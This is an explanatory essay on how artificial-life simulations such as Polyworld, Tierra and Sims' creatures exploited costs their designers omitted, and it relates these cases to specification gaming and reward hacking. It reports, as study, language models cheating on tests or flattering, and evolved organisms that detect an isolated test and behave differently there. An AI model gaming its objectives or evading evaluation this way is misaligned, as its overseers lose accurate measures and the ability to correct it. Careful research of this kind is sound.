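# Free offspring and free energy: how artificial life simulations exploit costs their designers left out

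## Energy, reproduction and objectives in artificial worlds

In the early 1990s, Larry Yaeger of Apple Computer built Polyworld, a simulated world of computer creatures. For a time, every newborn received a supply of energy that was not deducted from its parents. Populations evolved whose members rarely left their home area and mated with, killed and ate their neighbours. Yaeger called them "indolent cannibals".

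Polyworld was a program in artificial life, a field that *POLYWORLD* (Yaeger, 1993) described as the study of "man-made living systems". The field has a "wet" branch that looks for new physical materials for life, but Polyworld and its relatives are computer programs. Polyworld's creatures became cannibals, although nobody programmed them to. Understanding how this happened requires knowing how such a program runs, where its energy comes from, and in what sense it has a goal.

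### How a simulated population evolves

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, but not biology. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains how a computer program supplies each of these. The program replicates an individual by copying a data structure, introduces variation by randomly changing some elements of the copy, and can select in more than one way.

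Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes a flat plane where food grows and agents move about. Each agent's brain is a small neural network, made of simple numerical units that pass signals to one another. The network takes in a strip of pixels showing what lies in front of the agent, the agent's current energy level and a random number. Its outputs drive seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening the field of view, and lighting up part of the body. The program has no rule linking hunger to eating or an attack to flight, so any such link has to evolve or be learned.

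The genome is a string of genes, each of them an 8-bit number from 0 to 255. The program turns a gene into a trait by placing it on a scale between a minimum and a maximum that the experimenter sets:

size = minimum size + (gene ÷ 255) × (maximum size − minimum size)

If sizes run from 1 to 5, a gene value of 51, which is a fifth of 255, gives a size of 1.8. Other genes set strength, top speed, life span and the layout of the brain. The strengths of the connections in the brain start at random, rather than being set by the genome, and change as the agent lives.

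To reproduce, two agents must overlap on the plane while both express the mating behaviour strongly enough. The program then splices their genomes together (crossover), flips some of the bits (mutation) and builds a child from the result. An agent dies when its life span runs out or its energy reaches zero, and its body becomes a piece of food. In Yaeger's larger runs, with over 300 agents, a typical life lasted about 500 time steps and the first offspring came after about 100. One step took about 13 seconds on a graphics workstation of the period, so 500 generations took about a week.

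In this loop, only agents whose genes lead them to eat and mate enough pass on those genes, and no separate step evaluates how good an agent is.

### Selection with and without a written goal

Many digital evolution experiments do include a check on which individuals may reproduce. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder decides which animals may mate. The experimenter writes a fitness function, an explicit score that determines which individuals reproduce. Someone who wants a walking robot might score each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, and breed from the best. Engineers mostly work this way. Other experiments have no score or target. The digital organisms compete for something limited, such as food, processor time or memory, and those that reproduce before they disappear become the ancestors of the next generation.

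Polyworld used both an explicit fitness function and selection by survival alone. Some random first populations could sustain themselves from the start. For those that could not, Yaeger had the program maintain a minimum population, partly by crossing the agents that scored best on what he called an ad hoc fitness function. Agents earned credit for eating, mating, living a full life span, dying with energy in reserve, and simply moving. Once births alone sustained the population, the program stopped creating agents, and from then on, in his words, "there is no fitness function except survival".

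A designer who leaves out a fitness score still sets how much energy agents gain and use, and those amounts determine which agents survive. In Polyworld, for example, an agent's strength multiplies both the damage it does in a fight and all the energy it uses at every step. Whether strong or weak agents spread depends on how often fights make up for that extra consumption. Yaeger wrote no preference for either into the program, but he did set how much strength increases damage and energy use.

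An explicit fitness function has a different weakness, which two runs in the same simulator illustrate. *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's annotated page of recordings, includes a run in which the food kept moving from one quarter of the world to the next, and the agents evolved to reach each new patch fairly quickly. In another run with moving food, he used the complexity of the agents' neural activity as the fitness function. Complexity rose to roughly three times the level of an earlier series of runs, but the agents never paid much attention to the food. The two runs are not fully comparable, because the second world also had growing barriers, and selection by survival alone had not worked well there either. Still, selecting for complexity increased it without producing much behavior that would help the agents survive.

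### The energy ledger

An energy budget is the set of rules that say where simulated energy enters a world, what each action costs, and where the energy goes. It can be read like a set of accounts. These are the main entries for Polyworld in the version that Yaeger published, after he had changed the rule about newborns:

| Entry | What happens | Energy in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Food grows at a set rate, each piece with a random energy value within set limits | Rises |
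| Transfer | An agent eats; a dead agent becomes food; parents hand part of their energy to a child | Stays the same |
| Loss | Agents pay for every behaviour, for their neurons and synapses, and a fixed charge for being alive | Falls |

The charge for one time step is

energy used = strength × (sum of activation × price over all behaviours + neural charge + fixed charge)

where activation, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the agent expresses a behaviour. With invented prices, take an agent of strength 1.5 that does nothing but move, at activation 0.8 and a price of 2, with a neural charge of 0.5 and a fixed charge of 0.1. It uses 1.5 × (1.6 + 0.6), or 3.3 units. Thinking costs something here, and so does standing still.

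Each agent has two stores of energy. One keeps it alive, and the other determines how much food its body will yield. An attack drains only the first, so an agent killed in a fight can still provide plenty of food for the winner.

A simulated world conserves energy, in the sense used here, if energy can move around or drain away inside it but can enter only through declared sources. Yaeger tracked something close to this with a gauge that divided the difference between food energy in and food energy out by their sum. If 1,000 units come in and 600 go out, the gauge reads 0.25. He expected it to settle at zero in a world that conserved energy, but a reading of zero shows only that inflow and outflow balance. A world with an undeclared source can also balance if its inhabitants burn the extra energy as fast as it arrives.

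Birth is an easy place for such a source to hide. A newborn needs something to live on until it finds its first food, and the energy it has at birth, whoever supplied it, is its endowment. Suppose that two parents hold 60 units each and the child starts life with 40:

| | Before the birth | Parents pay for the endowment | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Second parent | 60 | 40 | 60 |
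| Child | none | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 160 |

In the last column, reproduction is an unpriced action: it creates something of value in the simulation without taking anything from the agents that perform it. The child receives 40 units of energy that came from no declared source. If the child keeps that energy and lives on it, the only effect may be to make survival a little easier. But other rules, each sensible by itself, allow agents to kill one another and allow bodies to become food. Under these rules, parents can kill and eat the child to take its energy. This makes possible a profitable cycle, a repeatable sequence of actions that leaves an agent where it started but with more energy.

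A designer therefore has to check the energy rules together. Under the published rules, a dead agent left food worth the energy remaining in its body "or a specifiable minimum". Whenever that minimum exceeded the energy left in the body, death would have created energy.

### Specification gaming and reward hacking

Outside artificial life, researchers mostly discuss such cases in terms from machine learning, especially reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The reward is usually a proxy objective, a measurable goal that the program optimises in place of what the designer wants. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, trainers wanted a robot arm to put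 a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

Polyworld counts as specification gaming only on a broad reading of the term. After the start-up phase it had no objective to satisfy, literally or otherwise, so on a strict reading the cannibals gamed nothing. Krakovna and colleagues, however, count the training environment as part of the task specification, and they treat a simulator bug as a false assumption, often one that never occurred to the designer. The free endowment is a mistake of that kind. The case still fits imperfectly, because the definition also requires an intention for the behaviour to violate, and Yaeger's hope of seeing complex survival strategies evolve was much vaguer than wanting one block on top of another.

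In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed reward signals from environments that lack a needed constraint, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments jointly define a task. In practice, fixing a flawed reward means writing a new one, while fixing a missing constraint means changing the world, as Yaeger did.

"Reward hacking" has a less settled meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses it for cases where a clever, easy solution formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent, as when a cleaning robot disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. The paper distinguishes this from "negative side effects", where the objective ignores part of the environment and the agent is therefore indifferent to damage there. A robot that knocks over a vase because that route is quicker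 has caused a side effect. An omitted cost can lead to either problem. If the designer sets no penalty for breaking vases, the robot breaks the ones in its way. If broken vases also earn points, it has a reason to look for more. Free newborns in Polyworld were closer to the second case, because the energy that the designer left out as a cost was itself the income.

Formal definitions also differ. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with the true one across a set of policies, or rules for choosing actions. The pair of rewards is hackable if switching from one policy to another could raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected true return, even if no actual system makes the switch. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward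 Hacking* (2025) restates. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that is best by the proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy earns a true return of 10, the policy that is best by the proxy earns 12, and a third policy, with a lower proxy return than the second, earns 15. This pair is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition but not by Laidlaw and colleagues', because optimising the proxy still improves on the reference policy.

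In everyday use, "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" overlap almost completely. Dharna and colleagues treat them as synonyms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) does too, but it also lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. Some authors reserve "reward hacking" for what happens during training. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note this narrower use and use "specification gaming" for cases where a finished model exploits flaws in a task a user gives it.

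*Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the distinction matters because either behaviour can occur without the other. A language model may learn flattery from a faulty training reward and never cheat on a test, or it may cheat on tests even though no faulty reward reinforced cheating. The older list *Specification gaming examples in AI* offers the most convenient division for comparing evolved creatures with trained models. It uses "specification gaming" for the whole class, including evolutionary algorithms that game a fitness function, and "reward hacking" for the cases that involve a reward.

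### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most evidence of exploits in artificial life comes from first-hand reports. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and published 32 anecdotes selected from 90 submissions. Such a collection can establish that an exploit happened and how the experimenter explained it, but not how many simulations ran without an exploit, because the editors wanted a "greatest hits".

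Formal analysis can prove, given stated assumptions, that omitting a cost from a simulation makes an exploit possible. Whether a particular search process will find that exploit usually has to be tested empirically.

Experiments can change one thing and measure what follows. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a known gap between proxy and true reward into a small artificial task, so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly. Such experiments are artificial, and some are loosely designed. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment that found specification gaming in reasoning models and rates it only "Weakly plausible", citing questionable prompting, an imprecise definition and too little variety in the prompts.

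Observing real incentive schemes, such as bounties, and trained AI systems in use can show whether people or AI systems exploit an omitted cost when no researcher has set up the opportunity. But these observations rarely separate the effect of the omission from that of other conditions at the time.

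## The original report: Polyworld and its "indolent cannibals"

All the first-hand evidence about the cannibals comes from Yaeger, who described them in his 1994 paper for the third Artificial Life conference, in an undated earlier draft, in a short text for the 1993 Ars Electronica festival, and in captions he later wrote for his recordings. These accounts agree about what the agents did but agree less about why, and the difference affects what the case is an example of.

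### Contact, killing and food

Yaeger assigned one neuron to each of the seven behaviours. An agent can eat, mate or fight only if the neuron for that behaviour passes an activation threshold and the agent overlaps the food, mate or victim. Mating requires both agents to express the behaviour, while a fight requires only one.

The energy that the victim of an attack loses is, in outline,

energy lost = attack factor × fighting activation × attacker's health energy × attacker's strength × attacker's size advantage

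where the experimenter sets the attack factor. A well-fed attacker does more damage than a starving one. The attack itself feeds nobody, however. To gain energy from a kill, an agent has to eat the body.

Eating refills both of an agent's energy stores and ordinary activity drains both, but an attack drains only the victim's health energy, the store that keeps it alive. An agent can therefore benefit from killing a newborn. If the newborn starts with 40 units in each store and a neighbour kills it at once, its body becomes food containing 40 units of energy.

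Yaeger's cap on the number of agents may also have mattered, although he does not connect it with the cannibals. He set the cap to keep the computation manageable, and in a full world an attempt to mate can fail for that reason alone. In *Polyworld Movies* he describes a different population that bred up to the cap so fast that agents with other habits could no longer reproduce. Once a world is full, each death opens a place for the next pair to mate, and agents that always have a partner within reach have a good chance of being that pair.

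### Colonies that stayed at home

Under these rules, a few types of population kept appearing in separate simulations. Yaeger called them species, meaning groups with a common behaviour. The "frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed with their eating and mating behaviours always on. They ran into food and partners often enough to survive in a world with no barriers and edges that wrapped around. The "edge runners" circled the border of the world, where they met mates and found the bodies of runners that had died.

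The indolent cannibals, by contrast, stayed close to their parents and offspring. Yaeger wrote that they turned the world into "an almost zero-dimensional point". A large colony seen from above reminded him of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states.

Such colonies were most common in simulations run before parents had to give energy to their young. In *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger recalls that for a while he got no other kind of population, "to the point that it began to worry me". He then realised how easy the offspring's free energy had made life for the colonies.

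An agent in such a colony could meet all its needs in one place. A child could survive and become another mating partner, or a neighbour could kill and eat it and then mate again. "Why leave home?" Yaeger asks in the caption. He did not record how often children survived or were eaten.

### Making parents pay

Yaeger fixed this by making the parents supply the child's energy. In the published version, each agent has a gene that sets the fraction of its remaining energy it gives to a child, and the child starts with the sum of its parents' contributions. If one parent has 60 units and a fraction of 0.25, and the other has 80 units and a fraction of 0.5, they give 15 and 40 units. The child starts with 55, and the parents keep 45 and 40. A second birth immediately after would take another 11.25 and 20 units from them. Constant mating therefore drains an agent's energy, and eating the child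 can return no more than the parents gave it, unless the minimum food value of a dead body is higher.

A parent's health energy determines how much energy it gives its offspring, but Yaeger does not say whether the parent also loses the same amount from its other energy store, which determines its value as food. If it did not, each birth would still have increased the total edible energy in the world.

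Yaeger also does not report what evolution did with the new gene. Selection could have pushed the fraction down to the lowest value the experimenter's settings allowed, leaving newborns with very little energy. He saw that two interbreeding groups might evolve to differ only in how much energy they invested in their young, much as the sexes do in some animals, but he had not yet built a way to observe this.

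After the repair, the colonies' behaviour shrank to "only an occasional flare-up" near the corners of the world, according to the paper. Agents that steer badly get stuck in corners, and when enough of them collect there, mates become easy to find. Some of these gatherings lasted a long time, and Yaeger suggested that they might also isolate a group genetically, since its members breed mostly with one another.

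In *Polyworld Movies* he goes further, saying that after the repair he never again saw the static cannibal populations, though he still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms. Both statements can be true if the flare-ups were local gatherings in an otherwise mixed world, while the earlier cases were whole populations living as static cannibals.

### The corpse-removal experiment

To test whether the agents stayed together for the free meat, Yaeger removed the food that dead agents normally left behind, so killing a neighbour could no longer feed anyone. Sedentary colonies still emerged. He concluded that their main evolutionary benefit was "the ready availability of mates", not the food supply.

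Yaeger had already made the point in the 1993 festival text, where he called the name "cannibal" "somewhat of a misnomer". That text does not mention the free energy and presents the parents' contribution to their young as one of Polyworld's rules.

This experiment is the strongest causal evidence in the report, because it changed one rule and checked whether the behaviour survived. Its weakness is that Yaeger does not say whether he ran it before or after he made parents pay. The undated draft by Yaeger describes the experiment in the same words and does not settle the order either. With two rules in play, there are four possible worlds:

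| | Dead agents become food | Dead agents leave nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Newborns' energy is free | Static colonies were common | Colonies emerged here or in the world below |
| Parents supply the energy | Colonies appeared occasionally, near corners | Colonies emerged here or in the world above |

If the experiment came before the repair, newborns still arrived with free energy. Nobody could eat them, but they could live on that energy until they mated, and their own children would arrive with more. The result would then show only that the colonies did not need cannibalism, since they might still have needed the free energy.

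If the experiment came after the repair, the colonies formed without free newborns or edible corpses as sources of energy to keep the agents in place. Yaeger's explanation would then be much stronger, but it might apply only to the occasional gatherings in corners, not to the populations that had filled whole worlds.

His later caption slightly favours the earlier date. In the paper he says that he still observed "the emergence of such species" without corpse food, which sounds like whole populations, and in the caption he says that static populations never returned after the repair. Both can be true if the experiment came before the repair. But this is weak evidence, because both remarks are loosely worded and *Polyworld Movies* in its present form also describes work that Yaeger presented in 2008.

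Yaeger begins the same caption by saying that the cannibals were "more like lazy, umm, maters", which is the conclusion he had reached in 1993. The caption can still look like a retraction of that conclusion, because he also writes that children "became an excellent energy source" and does not mention the corpse-removal experiment.

The two explanations are easier to reconcile if they answer different questions. Nearby mates gave agents a reason to stay together, and free energy let them keep reproducing in one spot without looking for food elsewhere. Once parents had to give up energy for each birth, a colony that never moved would have run out of energy unless enough food happened to grow within reach.

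The behavior that evolved later fits this reading. In his most recent simulation at the time of the paper, Yaeger saw swarms whose members stayed close to one another while the group drifted across the world. He explained that they found partners as easily as the cannibals had, but also reached new food as the old supply ran out. After the repair, then, agents still benefited from staying together, but apparently no longer from staying in one place. The swarms also had a newer neural network design, though, so the energy rule may not be the only reason they moved.

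### Two gauges and a missing count

Yaeger followed each simulation on two gauges that he considered especially important. Neither could have decided between mates and meat.

The first gauge tracked where the agents came from. In his terms, an agent is "born" if two others produced it by mating, and "created" if the program inserted it to start or top up the population. The gauge shows

share born = agents born ÷ (agents born + agents created)

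The gauge starts at zero. If the program creates 100 agents and then stops, the gauge reads 0.9 after 900 births and 0.99 after 9,900. It approaches 1 in a successful simulation and peaks well below that in an unsuccessful one. A colony that breeds on free energy would score very well, because the gauge counts births regardless of where the offspring's energy comes from.

The other measure is the comparison of food energy in with food energy out, introduced in the previous section. Yaeger plotted three versions. One includes the food present at the start, so it begins at 1 and should fall towards zero. Another leaves that food out. It begins at zero and quickly turns negative, presumably because agents are eating food that wasn't counted as income, and should then climb back. The last shows each time step separately and fluctuates around the average.

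Whether free newborns would have shown up on this gauge depends on how the program recorded dead bodies, which Yaeger does not explain. Suppose 1,000 units of food grow and agents eat all of it, along with 400 units of energy from newborns that took no energy from their parents. If only grown food counts as income, the gauge reads (1,000 − 1,400) ÷ 2,400, or about −0.17, and someone watching it might notice that the agents are eating more than the world grows. If bodies also count as income when they turn into food, 1,400 units come in, 1,400 go out, and the gauge reads zero. In the caption, Yaeger worries about the monotony of the populations and does not mention a gauge reading.

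Yaeger does not give the number of simulations, the proportion that produced cannibals, or the share of a colony's energy that came from bodies, and the paper has no table of results that would supply these figures. He says the tools were mainly meant to help create intuitions, not to support detailed quantitative analysis. He describes only simulations that succeeded by his own standard, and he had not compared the genomes of the groups he called species. The phrase "most prevalent" is the paper's only indication of how common the cannibals were before the repair.

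The before-and-after comparison has problems too. Yaeger was changing the program almost continuously, and at some point he replaced the agents' neural networks with a different design. He thought this change probably mattered for the most complex behaviours, which never appeared in agents with the older networks. The new design might also have made sedentary colonies less common. Taking energy from parents for each offspring also reduced the total energy entering the world, and Yaeger had observed that populations did better in simulations with more energy. Some of the decline could therefore have come from a general shortage of energy.

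He acknowledged that anyone, including himself, would struggle to reproduce many of the early results precisely, although he had kept snapshots of the code and settings. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that whole species had emerged "with and without any of a variety of errors in the code". He did not say which species or which errors, but the remark is a reason to be cautious about attributing a behaviour to a single mistake.

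In 2004, Yaeger released a revived version of Polyworld and said he believed its core simulation engine was fully functional. A researcher could still make the missing comparison by adapting this version to run each of the four worlds in the table many times and counting the colonies. The results would apply to the modern program, which may differ in important ways from the one that first produced the cannibals.

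### How the story changed

Levy (1992) published an account of the cannibals in *Artificial Life* before Yaeger's paper came out. It described a "cannibal cult" whose members formed "grotesque clumps". Inside a clump, an agent could mate, fight and eat without moving. Yaeger similarly emphasizes that everything was within reach.

Later accounts emphasized food more. In a 1998 review of Yaeger's paper for a university seminar, Naphtali Budarham wrote that the cannibals had enjoyed "free meals" until agents had to give some of their energy to their offspring. The summary is fair and includes the fix, but it omits the corpse-removal experiment and the conclusion that mates mattered more than food.

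The version that most AI researchers know comes from a public list of examples that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began collecting in 2018. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, credits the entry "Indolent Cannibals" to an anonymous form submission and cites Yaeger's 1994 paper as the original source. According to the entry, giving birth took no energy, and one species evolved to stay put and spend most of its time "mating in order to produce new children", who then served either as food or as partners for producing more food.

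The entry is roughly right about what the energy rules left out. In the published rules, mating uses energy, like every other behaviour, but the energy inside the newborn had been free. The entry is less accurate about motive. It treats mates as useful because they produce more food, whereas Yaeger concluded that the colonies formed mainly because mates were close by, and that food from corpses was secondary. "In order to" also suggests a plan, but agents with certain genes simply left more descendants. The experiment that contradicts the entry's account appears in the cited source, a few lines below the passage about free energy.

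Journalists shortened the story again. Simonite (2018) included it in a Wired list of misbehaving algorithms under the heading "Infanticide" and wrote that one species had evolved to "subsist on a diet of its own children". Boing Boing reproduced the wording of Krakovna's list, and Kotaku reported that her list had drawn new attention after game developer Jim Crawford and others shared it on Twitter.

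By then, accounts described the behaviour as a way of feeding, though Yaeger had attributed it mainly to convenient mating. He never measured what the colonies ate, and food also grew in their world. His own word, "cannibals", probably helped the shorter version spread.

### Was anything rewarded?

The story usually appears among examples of reward hacking or specification gaming, although Polyworld had no written objective after its start-up phase. Krakovna and colleagues (DeepMind, 2020) give the example of a student who earns a mark by copying someone else's homework instead of learning the material, but the cannibals had no equivalent of that mark.

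Polyworld's ad hoc fitness function may have favored the indolent cannibals, but the score mattered only until births could maintain the population. Even before then, some of the agents that Yaeger's program added were random. A sedentary cannibal would have scored well for mating and eating but badly for moving, and the experimenter could adjust the weight of each category.

Yaeger's 1993 text seems to give the opposite order, with the scoring stage beginning once a stable strategy has emerged. This is almost certainly a slip, because the stage was meant to keep a failing population going, and both the draft and the published paper place it before the stable strategy. The score may therefore have helped to select the founders of some cannibal colonies, although Yaeger does not say whether it did. But it cannot explain why the behaviour persisted for generations after the program stopped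 using the score.

The standard by which Yaeger judged whole simulations is a better candidate for an objective. He called a run successful if its agents could replace themselves through births, without the simulation having to create more. The cannibals fully met this standard but showed little of the complex behaviour he had built Polyworld to find. This looks like specification gaming, except that the standard determined which runs Yaeger wrote about, not which agents reproduced. Selection inside the world acted only on survival and births, and the cannibals succeeded at both.

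Krakovna also limits her category to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", as Kotaku quotes her. Polyworld's joggers were an uninspired solution to an easy world and are not considered hacks. The cannibals differ because of the accounting error, so their place on the list depends on how much of their behaviour the error caused. The repair suggests that it caused a good deal. The corpse-removal experiment suggests that eating the young, which made the story famous, was not essential.

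"Reward hacking" is therefore a poor name for this case. Krakovna and colleagues' broader category fits better because it also covers faults in the simulated environment. Yaeger's evidence supports the claim that free newborns helped sedentary colonies spread, but not that the agents lived by eating their children.

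## Other reports of free energy and free copying in digital evolution

Polyworld did not charge for the energy in a newborn. Other simulations did not charge for using a neighbour's code, reserving memory, starting life in a tall body or some kinds of movement, and their populations also came to depend on these omissions. The reports vary in quality; one includes printed program code, while the only evidence for another is a single quoted phrase.

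### Copying with a neighbour's code

Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, is a simulated computer inhabited by short programs in a simplified machine code. The programs share a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions. Processor time serves as their energy and memory as their living space. Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that each run began with a single program of 80 instructions, which he had written by hand and called the ancestor.

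To reproduce, the ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that size. A routine then copies its instructions into the block one at a time. The first replication takes 839 steps of processor time and each later one takes 813. When the memory is about 80% full, a part of the system called the reaper begins deleting programs from the front of a queue. Programs move towards the front as they age, and faster if they make errors.

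Only the owner of a block of memory may write in it, but any program may read or run what it contains. Programs also call routines by pattern instead of by address. The system searches outwards for the nearest matching pattern, usually within a limit of 200 to 400 instructions, regardless of which program owns the code. A program can therefore use a neighbour's copying routine without penalty. It spends its own processor time on the copying, but only the neighbour has to carry the routine and copy it into its offspring.

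A single flipped bit can produce a program that exploits this. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the marker at the start of the copying routine, and flipping one bit makes that marker identical to the one for the program's end. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions into its child. The child has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. Next to an ancestor, however, its call reaches the ancestor's routine, which copies the child's 45 instructions.

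The ancestor's copying loop takes 10 steps for each instruction it copies, so a parasite that leaves out 35 instructions saves about 350 of the 813 steps needed to reproduce. The benefit depends on how Tierra allocates processor time. If every program gets equal slices, the parasite reproduces much sooner than its host. If slices are proportional to length, the parasite gets only 45/80 of the host's time, which cancels nearly all of the saving. The communities whose ecology Ray studied in detail ran under rules that favoured short programs.

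When hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within range. Their failed calls count as errors, so the reaper deletes the parasites, and the hosts recover. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey.

Longer runs produced hosts that resisted the parasites and then further ways of exploiting other programs:

| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
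|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | With its own copying routine |
| First parasite | 45 | With a neighbour's routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | With its own routine; the first parasite dies out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | With a neighbour's routine, even that of the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | With its own routine, and with the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Only next to similar programs, which pass control to one another |
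| Cheater | 27 | By sitting between social programs and capturing control as it passes |
| Smallest self-replicator | 22 | With its own routine, in 146 steps |

The first parasites used only their hosts' code, and Ray notes that they harmed the hosts only by competing with them. The hyper-parasites took energy in a more literal sense. When a parasite calls a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control to the parasite. It loads the hyper-parasite's own location and length into the parasite's processor. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

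### Why Ray did not repair it

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) wrote that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes that its creator had neither designed nor preconceived. He originally wrote Tierra's ancestor for debugging and gave it only the ability to replicate itself. He expected the operating system's rules to determine which relationships could arise, and he listed parasite and host among the possibilities. But he told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types."

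Ray also had some evidence that parasites increased diversity. In one experiment he switched off mutation, put hosts of 20 different lengths into the memory and ran the system for 30 million instructions. Only the eight shortest kinds survived. When he repeated this with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 kinds survived, including the parasite. He compares the effect to that of a keystone species, which keeps competitors from eliminating one another. But he reports only one run of each, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

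Ray also saw exploitation as the way programs acquired new things to adapt to. At first, selection favoured programs that replicated with less processor time. Once parasites existed, it also favoured resistance to them, and then ways around the resistance. In his words, the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". In the 1991 chapter, Ray also quotes the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that devices with this freedom would not be useful for human purposes, because their criteria might diverge from ours.

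Whether Tierra's parasites are a fault therefore depends on the purpose of the simulation. Ray hoped eventually to insert useful software into the programs and reward them with processor time according to how well it worked. A program that earned this reward by running its neighbour's software would then be a nuisance, even though the memory rule would be the same.

Tierra is also the best documented of these cases. Ray printed the ancestor's code, so a reader can follow how the flipped bit leads to a length of 45, and he tested several of the programs against one another with mutation switched off. He also writes that parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run. This describes a regular outcome, though it is not a count of runs with and without parasites.

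### Processor time for empty memory

Another Tierra program obtained extra energy directly. It appeared in a run of 15 billion instructions in which each program's slice of processor time equalled the size of its memory block. This rule removes the advantage of being short but rewards programs for reserving memory they do not need.

The program had 36 instructions. It calculated its length, then doubled that number when reserving memory for its child. Each child therefore received a block with room for 72 instructions and twice the processor time, because the system based processor time on the size of the block, regardless of how much of it the child used.

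The doubling added steps to the program's copying loop. The loop counted down from the reserved size, so it now had to count down twice for every instruction it copied. According to Ray, this added three steps to a loop that would otherwise take 15 steps to copy three instructions, so the program used six steps per instruction instead of five. With a double share of processor time, those six steps were equivalent to three, compared with the ancestor's 10.

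Reserving empty memory also fills the world sooner, which brings more deletions. The reaper chooses programs by their place in the queue, regardless of how much memory they hold, so the extra deletions are spread across the whole population, while the program that reserved the memory keeps all the extra time. Ray describes the doubling as an adaptation and proposes no fix. Basing each time slice on the number of instructions a program actually contained would have removed the benefit.

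### Suffocation in *Species*

*Species: Artificial Life, Real Evolution* is a computer game that simulates evolution by natural selection. In 2018 its development blog reported the removal of "a survival strategy where creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves".

Most readers know that phrase from *Specification Gaming Examples*, which quotes it and credits the post to Schumacher. The list adds that the programmer "had to remove" the strategy but does not explain how suffocation produced energy. Lack of oxygen could have reduced a creature's energy use below zero, so that the simulation added energy instead of subtracting it. A rule could also have turned damaged tissue into energy without subtracting enough from the body. A lower limit on energy use would fix the first error, while fixing the second would require correctly tracking how much energy a body contains.

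The phrase describes a survival strategy, which suggests that the creatures benefited while still alive. In Polyworld, by contrast, one agent had to die before another could eat it. "Could gain" leaves some doubt about whether whole populations evolved the behaviour or the developer noticed that it was possible. The entry is reasonable evidence that the game contained such a loophole and that the developer closed it, but it gives no information about how common the behaviour was.

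### Free height

In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims published simulations of creatures built from connected blocks, whose bodies and neural networks evolved together. For movement on land, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that he hoped the creatures would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some somersaulting to travel further.

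The physics was correct here. If two bodies have the same weight and one has its centre of mass twice as high, it has twice as much potential energy, which falling turns into speed. But evolution could make a body taller without using any energy to raise it. Height therefore closely resembles the energy of Polyworld's newborns, since in both cases creatures began life with energy that had not come from anywhere in the simulation.

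Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started scoring its movement, so a tall creature's initial fall no longer counted.

Peter Krcah met a similar problem with creatures bred to jump, and his first repair failed. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, which still put no penalty on tall bodies. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and improved the score nearly tenfold.

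Charles Ofria also found that a check could miss the behaviour he wanted to stop. His digital organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to prevent any improvement in their replication rate. After each mutation, his system tested the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating there. After he varied the inputs, they performed the tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test and then replicated faster outside it. He finally fixed this by tracking replication in the real population and deleting any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

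Engineers have similarly failed to penalise the use of materials and time. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier method, but one lens was more than 20 metres thick, which the problem's formal requirements did not rule out. In one project that limited processor use, GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping did not count towards the limit.

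### Free energy from physics errors

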